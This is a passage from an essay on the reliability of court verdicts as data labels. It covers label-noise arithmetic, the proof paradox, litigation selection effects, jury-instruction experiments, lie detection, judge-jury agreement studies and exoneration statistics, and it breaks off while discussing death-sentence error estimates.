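If a model is right 90% of the time and 25% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25, or 70%. A model that was always right would score 75%.

The formula equals e + a(1 − 2e), so label error also shrinks the measured differences between models. When e is 0.25, a ten-point lead in true accuracy appears as a five-point lead. The better model still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

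Training can also work despite errors of this kind. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) examines a simple classifier that compares each new item with the average of the labeled examples. With unlimited data, flipping each label at random with a fixed probability e below one half multiplies the learned pattern by 1 − 2e but changes none of the classifier's decisions.

All of this depends on independence, which *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines as zero correlation between labelers' mistakes, checked separately for each true answer. Court findings are likely to fail that test. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides human labelers' errors into those caused by difficult items, by a labeler's stable habits, and by passing lapses such as fatigue. Only lapses closely resemble random flips. If X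 forged its invoices well, the forgery may fool both the court and a model that reads the same documents. If a judge habitually trusts police witnesses, the resulting errors will all run in one direction, and a model can learn the habit.

The formula no longer holds if the model's errors are correlated with the court's. With the same 90% accurate model and 25% label error, the score could range from 65%, if the model is never wrong on the same cases as the court, to 85%, if it is wrong only on cases the court also got wrong. A model that copied the court exactly would score 100%, though its true accuracy would be only 75%.

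*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives some idea of how much the pattern of label errors matters in training. The model was trained on labels written by a language model and tested on labels from the same source, with the same kind of error. The paper estimates that random errors in 3.5% of labels would lower the model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while the same share of errors between easily confused categories would lower it by 1.3 points. Both losses are small, and the labels had nothing to do with courts, but the estimated loss from patterned errors is about thirteen times as large.

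The formula also fails when positive and negative labels have different error rates. In the invented court with 900 guilty defendants, 170 people were acquitted. On those cases alone, a model that always gave the true answer would match the label in 80 cases and score 47%, while a model that always answered "innocent" would score 100%.

### The gatecrasher

These calculations mostly assume that a verdict indicates that some probability passed a threshold. The best-known reason to doubt this assumption is the proof paradox. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organizers sue one spectator, chosen at random. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, which is enough if the civil standard means anything above 50%. Yet almost everyone thinks the organizers should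 lose.

If they could win, they could also win against everyone else in the crowd. That would produce 1,000 judgments, 499 of them false, each based on an accurate probability. A higher threshold does not remove the problem. Charles Nesson described a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners join in killing a guard and no evidence shows which one didn't take part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty. A dataset that labeled all of them guilty would have an error rate of 1%, but few people would accept convicting any of them on that probability alone.

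Supporters of probability thresholds have several replies. Kaye thinks the organizers' failure to offer anything better is suspicious, because further evidence should have been easy to get. A fact-finder may count that failure against them, which may lower the probability below 0.5. On this account, a verdict still reflects a probability, but one based on the parties' behavior as well as what they proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this reply doesn't obviously work for the gatecrasher or the prisoners, because the lack of evidence is stipulated in those examples and is nobody's fault. A few writers instead accept the unpopular result, with an argument much like Shaviro's about the hidden risks of eyewitness testimony.

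Other answers require more than probability. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed that evidence should be sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably have been different if the facts had been different. If the spectator had paid, an honest witness would probably not have testified that he climbed the fence, but the count of the crowd would have been almost exactly the same. If courts insist on sensitivity, a verdict carries information about the particular defendant that the bare statistic lacks. This helps a dataset builder, because a model trained on the 1,000 rodeo judgments could learn only that spectators don't pay. But sensitivity concerns what would have happened in a single case and isn't a probability, so a court could insist on it every time and still be wrong fairly often.

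Martin Smith, another philosopher, proposed that the evidence should give normic support, meaning that the claim it supports could be false only through something that calls for an explanation. If a witness says that the man climbed the fence and he had in fact paid, then the witness lied or made a mistake, and one can ask why. If the only evidence is the count and he turns out to have paid, there is nothing to explain, because 499 people did. On Smith's view, a verdict means that an error would be abnormal but not necessarily rare, since witnesses may be wrong quite often even if each mistake has its own explanation. A verdict based on an ordinary witness could therefore be proper at a lower probability than the 99% that is not enough to convict a prisoner, and there would be no general way to convert verdicts into probabilities.

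These two views differ on DNA evidence. In a "cold hit", police find a suspect only by searching a database for a match to the crime scene profile, and there may be little other evidence. Smith groups such matches with the rodeo statistics, while Enoch and his colleagues do not. Some American appeals courts have upheld convictions based on a cold hit alone, so in practice courts seem willing to convict on a statistic if it is extreme enough and concerns a trace that the offender left behind.

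Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo offer a third alternative, called relative plausibility. They think fact-finders compare the two sides' stories and choose the one that explains the evidence better, by a margin that depends on the standard of proof. The rodeo organizers have only a count of the crowd, not a story about this particular spectator. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (Lazic, 2026) argues that the theory is compatible with probability. If judgments of plausibility obey a few basic rules of consistency, comparing two stories amounts to dividing the probability of one by the probability of the other.

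That ratio does not give the probability that the winning story is true, because the two stories may not cover every possibility. Suppose the evidence makes the claimant's story 40% likely and the defendant's 20% likely, with the other 40% going to explanations that neither side offered. The claimant's story is twice as likely as the defendant's, but it is still more likely false than true. At least some courts guard against this error. In *Rhesa Shipping*, the House of Lords refused to let a judge choose between two unconvincing explanations by comparing them only with each other.

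A similar gap appears when a claim has several parts. Suppose the SEC must prove that X misstated its revenue and that it did so knowingly. If the evidence makes each part 70% likely, and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 49%. Yet courts usually treat a claim as proved when each of its parts is proved. Cheng's *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* avoids the problem by treating the civil standard as a ratio between the probabilities of rival stories. The SEC's full story, at 49%, is more likely than any single alternative, since the two stories with only one true part have a probability of 21% each and the story with neither has 9%. Rafal Urbaniak, a critic, points out that the alternatives together have a probability of 51%. Cheng's account may explain why the SEC should win, but labeling "X committed fraud" as true would still be wrong slightly more than half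 the time in cases like this one.

### Which disputes reach a judgment

The first worked example assumed that cases are spread evenly from hopeless to certain. Real cases probably aren't, because the parties decide which ones reach a court. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that disputes that go to trial are unusually close. If both sides can see who will win, they have little reason to pay for a trial and will usually settle.

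Klerman and Lee set out the model behind this argument in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. In the model, all disputes lie on a line ordered by how badly the defendant behaved, and the legal standard is a point on that line. The plaintiff wins every case in which the defendant behaved worse than the standard allows and loses the rest. Both parties know where the standard is, but each estimates the position of their own case with some error.

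Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly at the standard of proof and has a 50% chance of winning. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation less favorable to the plaintiff, which makes the chance 16%. If the claim is for $1 million and a trial would cost each side $100,000 more than settling, the plaintiff expects to gain $400,000 from a trial and won't settle for less. The defendant expects to lose $260,000 and won't pay more than that to settle, so they go to court. If they disagreed by just as much about a much weaker case, the plaintiff might estimate the chance at 2.2% and the defendant at 0.1%. Their estimates would then differ by only about two percentage points, and neither side would have good reason to pay for a trial.

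If tried cases cluster near the line, the error rates in the first example are too low for civil judgments. Suppose the probabilities of tried cases are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of between 0 and 1. Then calibrated fact-finders with a threshold of 0.5 would be wrong in 45% of their findings for each side. But this inference from close cases to frequent errors goes beyond Priest and Klein, who assume in their model that the court always places the case on the correct side of the line. A case can also be close in their sense when the facts are undisputed and the parties disagree only about whether the defendant's conduct was careless enough to be negligent. Their theory gives a reason to expect many hard cases among judgments, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many judgments are wrong.

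Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of trials if both sides had equal amounts at stake and could predict the outcome well. This is the article's most famous prediction, but it has not held up well. Steven Shavell showed that any rate of plaintiff victory is possible when one side knows more than the other. For example, a defendant who knows that the evidence is damning will probably accept a settlement offer, while one who knows that it is weak will refuse. The cases that reach trial are then mostly ones that favor defendants, rather than close ones. Klerman, Lee and Liu found in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* that close cases are still more likely to reach trial when neither side is fully informed.

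Priest and Klein also overestimated how many cases settle. They saw that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% settled, but judges decide many cases without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and note that it is often 20% or lower in other countries. The filter is therefore weaker than Priest and Klein supposed. Klerman and Lee also review a study by Joel Waldfogel, which found that plaintiffs won close to half of trials in types of case that rarely went to trial, but that their win rate varied widely where trials were more common.

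There is stronger evidence that settled and tried cases differ, though not always in the same direction. Medical experts who reviewed malpractice files found that 10% of claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one. Klerman found the opposite in private prosecutions from thirteenth-century England, where judges for a time sent cases to a jury even after the parties had settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82% of the cases that had not settled and 37% of those that had.

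Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, compared settlements and court awards in New York and found that their averages and overall spread were very similar. But similar amounts of money do not show that settled claims and claims decided in court were equally likely to be true.

Criminal cases are also filtered before trial. *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Doesn't Exist* (Allen and Elliott-Smith, 2026) argues that plea bargains, decisions not to prosecute and programs that divert defendants from court change the proportion of guilty people among those who go to trial. Suppose that in the invented court from earlier, 800 of the 900 guilty defendants plead guilty and none of the innocent ones do. The court then tries 100 guilty and 100 innocent people, and convicts 90 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent. As a result, 18% of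 convictions at trial are false, compared with 2.2% of all convictions, including guilty pleas.

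## Experiments and agreement studies on judges, jurors and defendants

Courts rarely put a number on the standards of proof, so researchers have asked people what the standards mean to them and watched how they decide invented cases. They have also tested whether people can detect lies and whether innocent people will plead guilty in return for a deal. Researchers can't count wrong verdicts in most of these experiments, because a fictional defendant is neither guilty nor innocent, but the experiments can show how fact-finders reach decisions and where errors are likely to occur.

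### Asking people for a number

Jurors disagree about what the criminal standard of proof, "beyond reasonable doubt", means. The NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (2008) surveyed more than 1,200 jurors from criminal trials in New South Wales, Australia. About 55% said it means being sure that the person is guilty, 23% chose "almost sure", and 12% chose "very likely".

Judges in England and Wales tell jurors to convict only if they are "sure", but people differ on how certain that means. In an interview with Oxford University Press (2018), the legal scholar Paul McKeown discussed a finding that only 51% of people took "sure" to mean 100% certain. He pointed out that the word can also mean "confident", and that people often ask "How sure?"

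*Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2025) analyzed a questionnaire completed by 1,152 people eligible for jury service and concluded that judges should always tell jurors what degree of probability justifies a guilty verdict. A later summary by the same researchers, *Are you sure?* (2026), warns of a serious risk that jurors will read "sure" as "absolutely certain". Jurors who read it that way will acquit more guilty people, while those who take it to mean "fairly confident" will convict more innocent ones. The same instruction can therefore produce either kind of label error, depending on who is on the jury.

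*A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* (Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies that asked people to express standards of proof as percentages. Judges tend to put proof beyond reasonable doubt close to 90% and preponderance of the evidence at 50% to 55%. Lay people's figures for reasonable doubt range from 65% to 90%, and most are well below 90%. Potential jurors in Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* put preponderance at around 75%, far above what the law requires. If jurors apply these thresholds in real cases, civil findings against defendants are more reliable than the legal standard suggests, and convictions are less reliable than it suggests.

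The wording of a judge's instruction on reasonable doubt can change the threshold people set for conviction. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson (2015) gave each of 200 employees of a British pharmaceutical company one of four definitions. Fifty people read a definition based on "proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act" in life's most important affairs, and their average threshold was 89%. Another fifty read one based on "doubt" that would make such a person "hesitate to act". Their average was 40%, and their answers varied much more.

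Dhami and her colleagues concluded that the "hesitate" wording, which ten American states use and courts have generally preferred, lowers the standard of proof. But participants were asked a different question for each definition. One group said how much proof would make them willing to find someone guilty, and the other said how much doubt would make them hesitate. Someone who would hesitate at 40% doubt presumably wants at least 60% proof, so the two averages are not on the same scale and the real gap is probably smaller. Separately, the survey by McKeown and his co-authors suggests that both definitions could lower the standard because they compare a verdict with important decisions in everyday life.

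Small additions to an instruction may matter too. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* tested five instructions on 896 mock jurors. Colorado's 2023 model instruction refers to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. Participants who read it were more confident of guilt than those who read the same text without that phrase. When the researchers looked at how people interpreted the phrase, over a third took it to put some burden of proof on the defense. Guilty verdicts were also most common among participants who read the Colorado instruction, though the paper presents this only as a description of the sample.

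Other comparisons have found less effect. *Beyond a reasonable doubt* (2026) asked 220 lay people about "sure" and "firmly convinced", the definition in American federal courts. It found no significant difference in how well people thought they understood each definition, or in how likely they thought each was to lead to a wrongful conviction. *Effects of judicial instructions and juror characteristics* (Mueller-Johnson, Dhami and Lundrigan, 2018) found that "sure" reduced disagreement between people compared with no definition, but did not make them more confident in applying the standard.

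### Inferring the threshold from decisions

Researchers can also infer the threshold from people's decisions. Hartsough and colleagues gave each of 5,468 online participants one short scenario. In the legal version, investigators had linked evidence such as DNA to a man called Mark, with a stated probability between 20% and 100%. Participants read an instruction on one of the two standards, or no instruction, and then said whether Mark had done it. The researchers plotted the share who said yes against participants' estimates of the evidence's strength. They defined the threshold as the strength at which half of the participants would say yes.

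| Instruction | Threshold in legal scenarios | Threshold in non-legal scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 82.6% | 66.1% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 60.7% | 52.2% |
| None | 55.1% | 36.1% |

Both instructions made people more cautious, and the criminal one had the larger effect, as the law intends. But the thresholds people applied were closer together than the 90% for criminal cases and just over 50% for civil cases that legal scholars usually give. Another version, in which Mark was explicitly facing a lawsuit, produced the same result. The researchers ran it because they suspected that people had applied the civil standard too strictly when the scenarios sounded criminal.

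They also varied the consequences for the person in the scenario. If jurors weighed how bad each possible mistake would be, as the threshold formula assumes, they should demand more evidence before sending someone to prison for ten years than for one. The size of the penalty had little effect, although a separate group had rated the larger penalties as clearly more severe. This is evidence against the formula as a description of how lay people decide, but not against using it to choose a legal standard.

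These thresholds describe groups rather than individuals. At 82.6%, half of the participants given the criminal instruction would convict, so some must convict on weaker evidence. Others in that group refused to say yes even when the evidence seemed irrefutable.

Stated and inferred thresholds can disagree even within the same study. Dhami (2008), in *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*, compared three ways of measuring the threshold. The first was to ask people directly for a percentage. The second was to derive a threshold from decision theory, which weighs how bad each kind of mistake would be. The third was to ask people how well each of a range of percentages fitted the phrase "reasonable doubt" and take the best fit. The three sets of thresholds differed significantly and were uncorrelated, yet they predicted verdicts equally well.

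One likely reason is that the methods measure different things. A stated percentage shows what someone thinks the words mean, while a decision also depends on how they read the evidence and how they feel about condemning someone. The verdict may even influence the percentage, since Hartsough and colleagues note that people who convict tend to give lower figures for reasonable doubt than people who acquit.

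This may explain some odd results for "firmly convinced". Dhami and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Horowitz and Kirkpatrick in which that definition produced the highest stated thresholds of the four tested. In a 1999 experiment by Koch and Devine, the same definition led to more guilty verdicts than no definition. Estimating label error requires knowing what jurors do, so inferred thresholds are probably a better guide than stated ones, even though they come from cases only a paragraph long.

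### Probable but not proved

A juror may think that a defendant is probably liable and still find for the defendant. The psychologist Gary Wells showed this in 1992 with a version of the proof paradox, the puzzle about verdicts based on statistics alone. Mock jurors had to decide whether a bus that caused an accident belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Some learned only that the company ran 80% of the buses in the area. Others heard from an attendant who had identified the bus as the company's and whose identifications were right 80% of the time.

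Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) explain in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* that people given either kind of evidence put the probability at about 80%, but those who heard from the attendant were far more likely to find the company liable. Later experiments have reproduced this result, now called the Wells effect.

Wells suggested that evidence affects a verdict only if the juror's belief about what happened also affects their belief about the evidence. If the bus belonged to another company, the attendant made a mistake, but the Blue Bus Company would still run 80% of the buses. His explanation resembles the proposal by Enoch, Spectre and Fisher that evidence should be sensitive to the truth. Another possibility is that jurors are reluctant to find a defendant liable when they can easily picture the accident happening without the defendant, as they can when the evidence is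 a traffic statistic.

The legal importance of the effect is less clear. Allen and Smiciklas argue that American courts have no general aversion to statistical proof, and that bare statistics can support a verdict if they are reliable enough. The reluctance to rely on statistics in these experiments may therefore come from jurors rather than legal rules.

Either way, if the jury finds for the Blue Bus Company and a dataset builder labels "the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company" as false, the jurors themselves might have thought that label 80% likely to be wrong.

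### Judging who is lying

Many findings depend on which witness the fact-finder believes. If the bookkeeper testifies that X's director told her to inflate the revenue, and the director denies it, the jury may have to decide mostly on credibility. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments on lie detection and found that people correctly judged about 54% of statements, when guessing would give 50%. People correctly judged 61% of true statements, but only 47% of lies.

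Suppose half of the disputed testimony in a set of trials is false and fact-finders perform at this level. They would believe 57% of the statements, and 46% of those would be lies. A statement they believed would therefore be only slightly more likely to be true than a disputed statement picked at random.

The more recent *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes research with similar findings. People tend to assume others are honest, and police officers and other professionals are not significantly better than lay people at detecting lies. In one study of interview transcripts, lay people were 54.7% accurate and experts 59.4%. People can reach around 70% with structured methods, such as revealing evidence to a suspect at a planned point in the interview or checking how detailed an account is.

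Loconte and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 373 people judged whether statements were true after seeing a prediction from a fictitious AI lie detector. The more confident the prediction, the more people departed from it, especially when the prediction was that the speaker was lying. The researchers suggest that the social consequences of accusing someone may partly explain this. Jurors may feel a similar reluctance, although they cannot believe both the bookkeeper and the director when the two contradict each other.

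Tests on courtroom footage have not found much higher accuracy. *LegalEye* (2025) describes a collection of 121 trial clips on which human viewers scored below 60%, even with full video and sound. But the clips' labels came from verdicts or corroborating evidence, so part of that score measures agreement with a court. The paper also cites an analysis of 230 court rulings that found courts rarely identified perjury.

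These figures don't measure the accuracy of trials, because participants in most lie-detection experiments see a short statement from a stranger and have nothing to check it against. A jury can compare the bookkeeper's account with invoices, emails and other witnesses, and X's lawyer can cross-examine her. The experiments suggest that findings based on documents are safer labels than findings based on how truthful a witness seemed. It may be possible to tell the two apart from a judge's written reasons, but not from a jury's verdict.

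### Innocent people who accept a deal

Most of the experiments above have no ground truth about guilt. Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins created it in *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma* (2013) by giving some students an opportunity to cheat. Each student solved some logic problems with a partner and others alone. The partner was secretly working for the researchers, and in half of the sessions asked for help with a problem that the student was supposed to solve alone. Most students helped, which broke the rules. In the other sessions the partner didn't ask for help, so the student was innocent.

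The researchers then accused all the students of cheating and offered them a deal. Students who admitted it would lose their payment for taking part, while those who refused would go before a university review board and face further penalties, including an ethics course, if the board found against them. Of the guilty students, 89% took the deal, as did 56% of the innocent ones.

As with verdicts, the share of guilty pleas that are false also depends on how many of the accused are innocent. If 90% of the accused were guilty and everyone behaved like these students, about 7% of guilty pleas would be false. If only half were guilty, the share would be 39%. The earlier example of an invented court included no guilty pleas from innocent defendants, which now looks too optimistic.

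The experiment involved only 76 students at one university, and the penalty for admitting guilt was small. Someone might give up a small payment to avoid a hearing but refuse to accept a criminal record. On the other hand, real defendants may feel more pressure to plead guilty because they are in jail awaiting trial or could face a far longer sentence if they lose at trial. The 56% figure is therefore good evidence that innocent people can plead guilty for practical reasons, but a poor estimate of how many defendants do.

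Later experiments suggest that the rate at which innocent people plead guilty depends on the circumstances. Kelsey Henderson and Lora Levett (2018) used a similar staged accusation and found that innocent students were more likely to plead guilty when an adviser recommended it. A court record usually shows that a defendant had a lawyer, but not what the lawyer advised.

### What mock trials leave out

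Experiments let researchers change one feature of a case and keep everything else the same. Dhami and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to do this with the standard of proof in real trials. But experiments achieve this control by leaving out much of what happens in court.

Participants in Dhami's 2015 study were given only a definition, with no case to consider. Hartsough's participants read a paragraph that stated the strength of the evidence as a percentage, which real jurors almost never receive. Participants in both studies answered without any group discussion. Discussion may correct a misunderstanding or spread one, so individual answers are an uncertain guide to a jury's verdict. Devine, Clayton and colleagues found 206 studies of real or mock juries that deliberated. Their review lists the definitions of key legal terms, the strength of the evidence and pretrial publicity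 among the factors with consistent effects on decisions.

Jurors in real trials also have to pay attention and remember the evidence. In an article on how well the jury system works, Zander (2026) revisits a 1992 survey of every case completed over two weeks in nearly all the Crown Courts of England and Wales. The courts dealt with about 3,000 cases in that time, including more than 800 trials. Five percent of jurors in one-day trials said they had difficulty remembering the evidence, compared with 27% in trials lasting more than a week. Nine percent of all jurors thought that at least one member of their jury could not really cope with the case.

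Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer, so real jurors may be more careful. Hartsough and colleagues doubt that this explains all of their results, because their participants were already stricter than the law requires under the civil standard. Dhami and colleagues cite studies that found few differences between mock and real jurors. Those studies help justify the experiments, but similar behavior doesn't show that either group reaches correct verdicts.

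### Comparing the judge with the jury

Agreement studies avoid most of these problems by using real trials. After the evidence, researchers ask the judge how he or she would have decided without a jury, then compare the answer with the verdict. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this for more than 3,500 American criminal trials in the 1950s (*The American Jury*, 1966). The National Center for State Courts collected similar data in 2000 and 2001 from Los Angeles, Washington, D.C., the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, reports essentially the same rate of agreement in the newer data as Kalven and Zeisel found almost 50 years earlier.

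The table leaves out trials in which the jury could not reach a verdict. The newer figures cover 290 trials.

| Judge's view and jury's verdict | Kalven and Zeisel | National Center for State Courts |
|---|---|---|
| Both guilty | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both not guilty | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge guilty, jury not guilty | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge not guilty, jury guilty | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed in 80% of the older cases and 77% of the newer ones. But Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that they would have agreed in 62% of cases by chance, because both convict most defendants.

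Judges also disagreed with acquittals far more often than with convictions. They would have acquitted only 3% of the defendants whom juries convicted in the older data, and 8% in the newer data, but they would have convicted more than half of those whom juries acquitted. Checking verdict labels against the judge's opinion would support nearly all the "guilty" labels and contradict most of the "not guilty" ones.

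The Crown Court survey found a similar but weaker pattern. Judges said that 4% of convictions and 25% of acquittals surprised them in light of the evidence. They still considered 71% of jury acquittals understandable, and defense barristers considered 84% understandable. These percentages are not directly comparable with the American ones, because being surprised by a verdict is different from disagreeing with it.

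### From agreement to accuracy

When a judge and jury disagree about whether someone committed a crime, one of them must be wrong about the facts. In the newer American data they disagreed in 23% of cases, so their error rates must add up to at least 23%. If judges are at least as accurate as juries, juries must be wrong in at least 11.5% of all cases in the data, which means they are at most 88.5% accurate.

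The rate at which judges and juries agree does not set a minimum accuracy for either, because both could be wrong in any case where they agree.

Spencer gets an estimate, rather than just an upper limit, by adding assumptions. Suppose that judges and juries are each right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

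p² + (1 − p)².

If judges and juries agree in 77% of cases, the formula implies that each is right either 87% or 13% of the time. It cannot show which, and Spencer assumes the higher figure. The same calculation gives 89% for Kalven and Zeisel's cases.

He expects these figures to be too high, if anything. The estimate of jury accuracy in the newer cases would fall from 87% to 82% if judges were ten percentage points more accurate than juries, or if shared evidence and prejudices added 6.5 percentage points to the rate of agreement. Both adjustments seem plausible, since judges have more experience than jurors and hear the same witnesses.

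Spencer also estimated separate error rates for convictions and acquittals. He used a statistical model that treats each defendant's true status as an unknown category, which he estimated from the two verdicts and the judge's and jurors' ratings of the evidence. In the simpler of his two preferred versions, about 72% of the defendants were guilty, and juries convicted 25% of the innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of the guilty ones. As a result, 10% of the convictions and 32% of the acquittals were wrong.

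Judges would have acquitted fewer guilty defendants than juries did, but they would have convicted more innocent ones, an estimated 37% of them. Replacing juries' verdicts with judges' opinions would therefore raise the labels' overall accuracy by only a few percentage points, and it might make the "guilty" labels slightly less accurate.

These are among the few estimates of error for ordinary verdicts, but they are rough. The estimate that 10% of convictions were false has a standard error of three percentage points, even before allowing for mistakes in the model. The 290 trials were not a random sample, and Spencer warns against applying the results to other courts, or even to all the cases in these four areas. The meaning of "guilty" in the model is also uncertain. If the judge and jury both acquit a guilty defendant because the evidence is weak, the model may class that person as not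 guilty. This is reasonable for a study of whether juries follow the law, but it would hide an error in a dataset about what happened.

The hardest problem is evidence that misleads everyone. Suppose that X's bookkeeper forged the accounts to frame the director. The judge and jury both find the forged accounts convincing and agree that the director is guilty. Spencer's simple formula treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. His fuller model accounts for how strong the evidence seemed, though he acknowledges that it ignores the effect of strong but misleading evidence.

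Looking only at clear cases would not help, because a good forgery, or a confident witness who has identified the wrong man, can make a case look clear. In a subset of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, judges and juries agreed in 91% of the cases the judge considered clear and 59% of those the judge considered close. But asking another person to judge the same evidence can't detect errors caused by misleading evidence. Detecting them takes new evidence, such as a DNA test that was not done at the time of the trial.

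## False convictions found by exoneration, DNA testing and mass reversal

New evidence can reveal mistakes that both the judge and the jury made. The National Registry of Exonerations collects such cases in the United States. Other researchers have tested old DNA samples, or asked prisoners whether they committed the crimes they were convicted of. Estimates of the share of convictions that are false range from well below 0.1% to more than 11%, partly because they cover very different groups of people.

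### What an exoneration is

*Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Registry, which three American universities run, had recorded 3,797 exonerations since 1989. The Registry lists a convicted person if an official with the authority to do so has declared them innocent or freed them from all legal consequences of the conviction. The second route includes pardons, acquittals at a retrial and dismissals of charges. New evidence of innocence must have played some part in the decision, though the official doesn't have to say so.

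An exoneration is another legal finding, with some of the same weaknesses as the conviction it replaces. A prosecutor may drop the charges because a key witness has died and a retrial would be hopeless. Toglia and colleagues warn that relief from a conviction doesn't automatically mean the person is innocent, and *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* notes that there is no clear external test of innocence for every case on the Registry. A dataset builder who changes a label from "true" to "false" after an exoneration is still relying on an official's decision, though a different official's.

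Exonerations are probably more reliable than ordinary acquittals because convictions are so hard to overturn. Toglia and colleagues describe a review of the first 200 Americans cleared by DNA evidence. Appeals courts had given only 28 of them any relief and had upheld the other convictions, often because they thought the evidence of guilt was "overwhelming".

The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes the case of Kerry Max Cook, whom Texas juries twice convicted of the same murder and twice sentenced to death. After winning another new trial, he accepted a plea deal in 1999 that let him go free. Two months later, DNA results linked genetic evidence on the victim's underwear to her former lover. The state's highest criminal court did not rule that Cook was innocent until June 2024. Anyone collecting labels in 2020 would have found two jury verdicts and a plea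 deal, all pointing to guilt.

### What the latest counts show

The Registry listed 147 exonerations for 2024 in that report. In its next report, it counted 97 for 2025 as of April 6, 2026, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, according to the excerpts in Levy's *April 14* (2026). The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the Registry learns of some cases late. It has since found eleven more exonerations from 2024, bringing that year's total to 158, and it expects the 2025 figure to rise too.

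The yearly totals also jump when someone uncovers a group of related cases. In 2022 the Registry recorded 105 drug exonerations, 99 of them in Cook County, Illinois. Most of the recent Illinois drug exonerations involve one Chicago police sergeant, Ronald Watts, who planted drugs and weapons with the help of fellow officers. More than 200 people have now cleared their names in the Watts cases. The rise in 2022 does not measure how many innocent people courts convicted that year, because the convictions were much older.

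The recorded causes of false convictions depend on who looks for them, as well as on how trials go wrong. The table compares the American exonerations of 2024 with 144 cases in *European exonerations*. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many cases have several causes.

| Contributing factor | United States, 2024 | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 72% | 33% |
| Official misconduct | 71% | 17% |
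| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | 25% |
| Mistaken eyewitness identification | 26% | 24% |
| False confession | 15% | 35% |

European police may commit less misconduct, but they may also face less scrutiny. Of the 144 European exonerations, 132 involved no formal review body. In the United States, innocence organizations or special units in prosecutors' offices worked on 93 of the 147 cases, and these groups have the time and legal powers to look for hidden files.

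The American pattern continued in 2025, when false or misleading forensic evidence contributed to 40% of exonerations and official misconduct to 72%. The most common form of misconduct was withholding evidence that would have helped the defense, which happened in 55 of the 70 cases (Levy, 2026, *April 29; National Registry*). The juries and trial judges in those cases could not take that evidence into account because they didn't know it existed.

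In about a third of the 2025 cases, no crime had occurred. Some defendants went to prison for a death that was an accident or a suicide. A label such as "X killed Y" can therefore be wrong about whether there was a killing, as well as about who did it.

False convictions usually take a long time to correct. People exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. A dataset of recent convictions will therefore contain very few exonerations, however many of the convictions are false. A dataset builder who compared exoneration rates for convictions from 2000 and 2022 might wrongly conclude that courts had become more accurate.

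### Why a count is not a rate

Calculating a false conviction rate requires the number of false convictions and the number of convictions in which they could have been found, and the Registry provides neither. In 2006 the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia wrote that American convictions had an error rate of 0.027%. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this claim "silly". The figure came from dividing known exonerations, almost all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion. It would be correct only if every innocent person convicted of any felony had already been exonerated.

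Death sentences show how much exoneration depends on scrutiny after conviction. They made up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but about 12% of exonerations between 1989 and early 2012, an overrepresentation of more than 130 to 1. A difference that large is hard to explain by trial error alone, although capital murder trials may well go wrong more often than others. Prisoners on death row usually keep their lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly, whereas most other convicted people never have a lawyer again.

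About 95% of American felony convictions come from guilty pleas, but in 2015 the National Registry of Exonerations reported that about 15% of exonerated people had pleaded guilty. Drug cases since then have probably raised that share. On those figures, a conviction at trial is roughly 100 times as likely to end in exoneration as a guilty plea. Some of the gap exists because trials tend to involve more serious crimes. The rest could be because innocent people rarely plead guilty, or because hardly anyone checks when they do.

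### Estimating errors among death sentences

Gross and colleagues based their method on the unusual attention that death row cases receive. They studied all 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. By the end of that period, 117 of them (1.6%) had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that would exonerate them.

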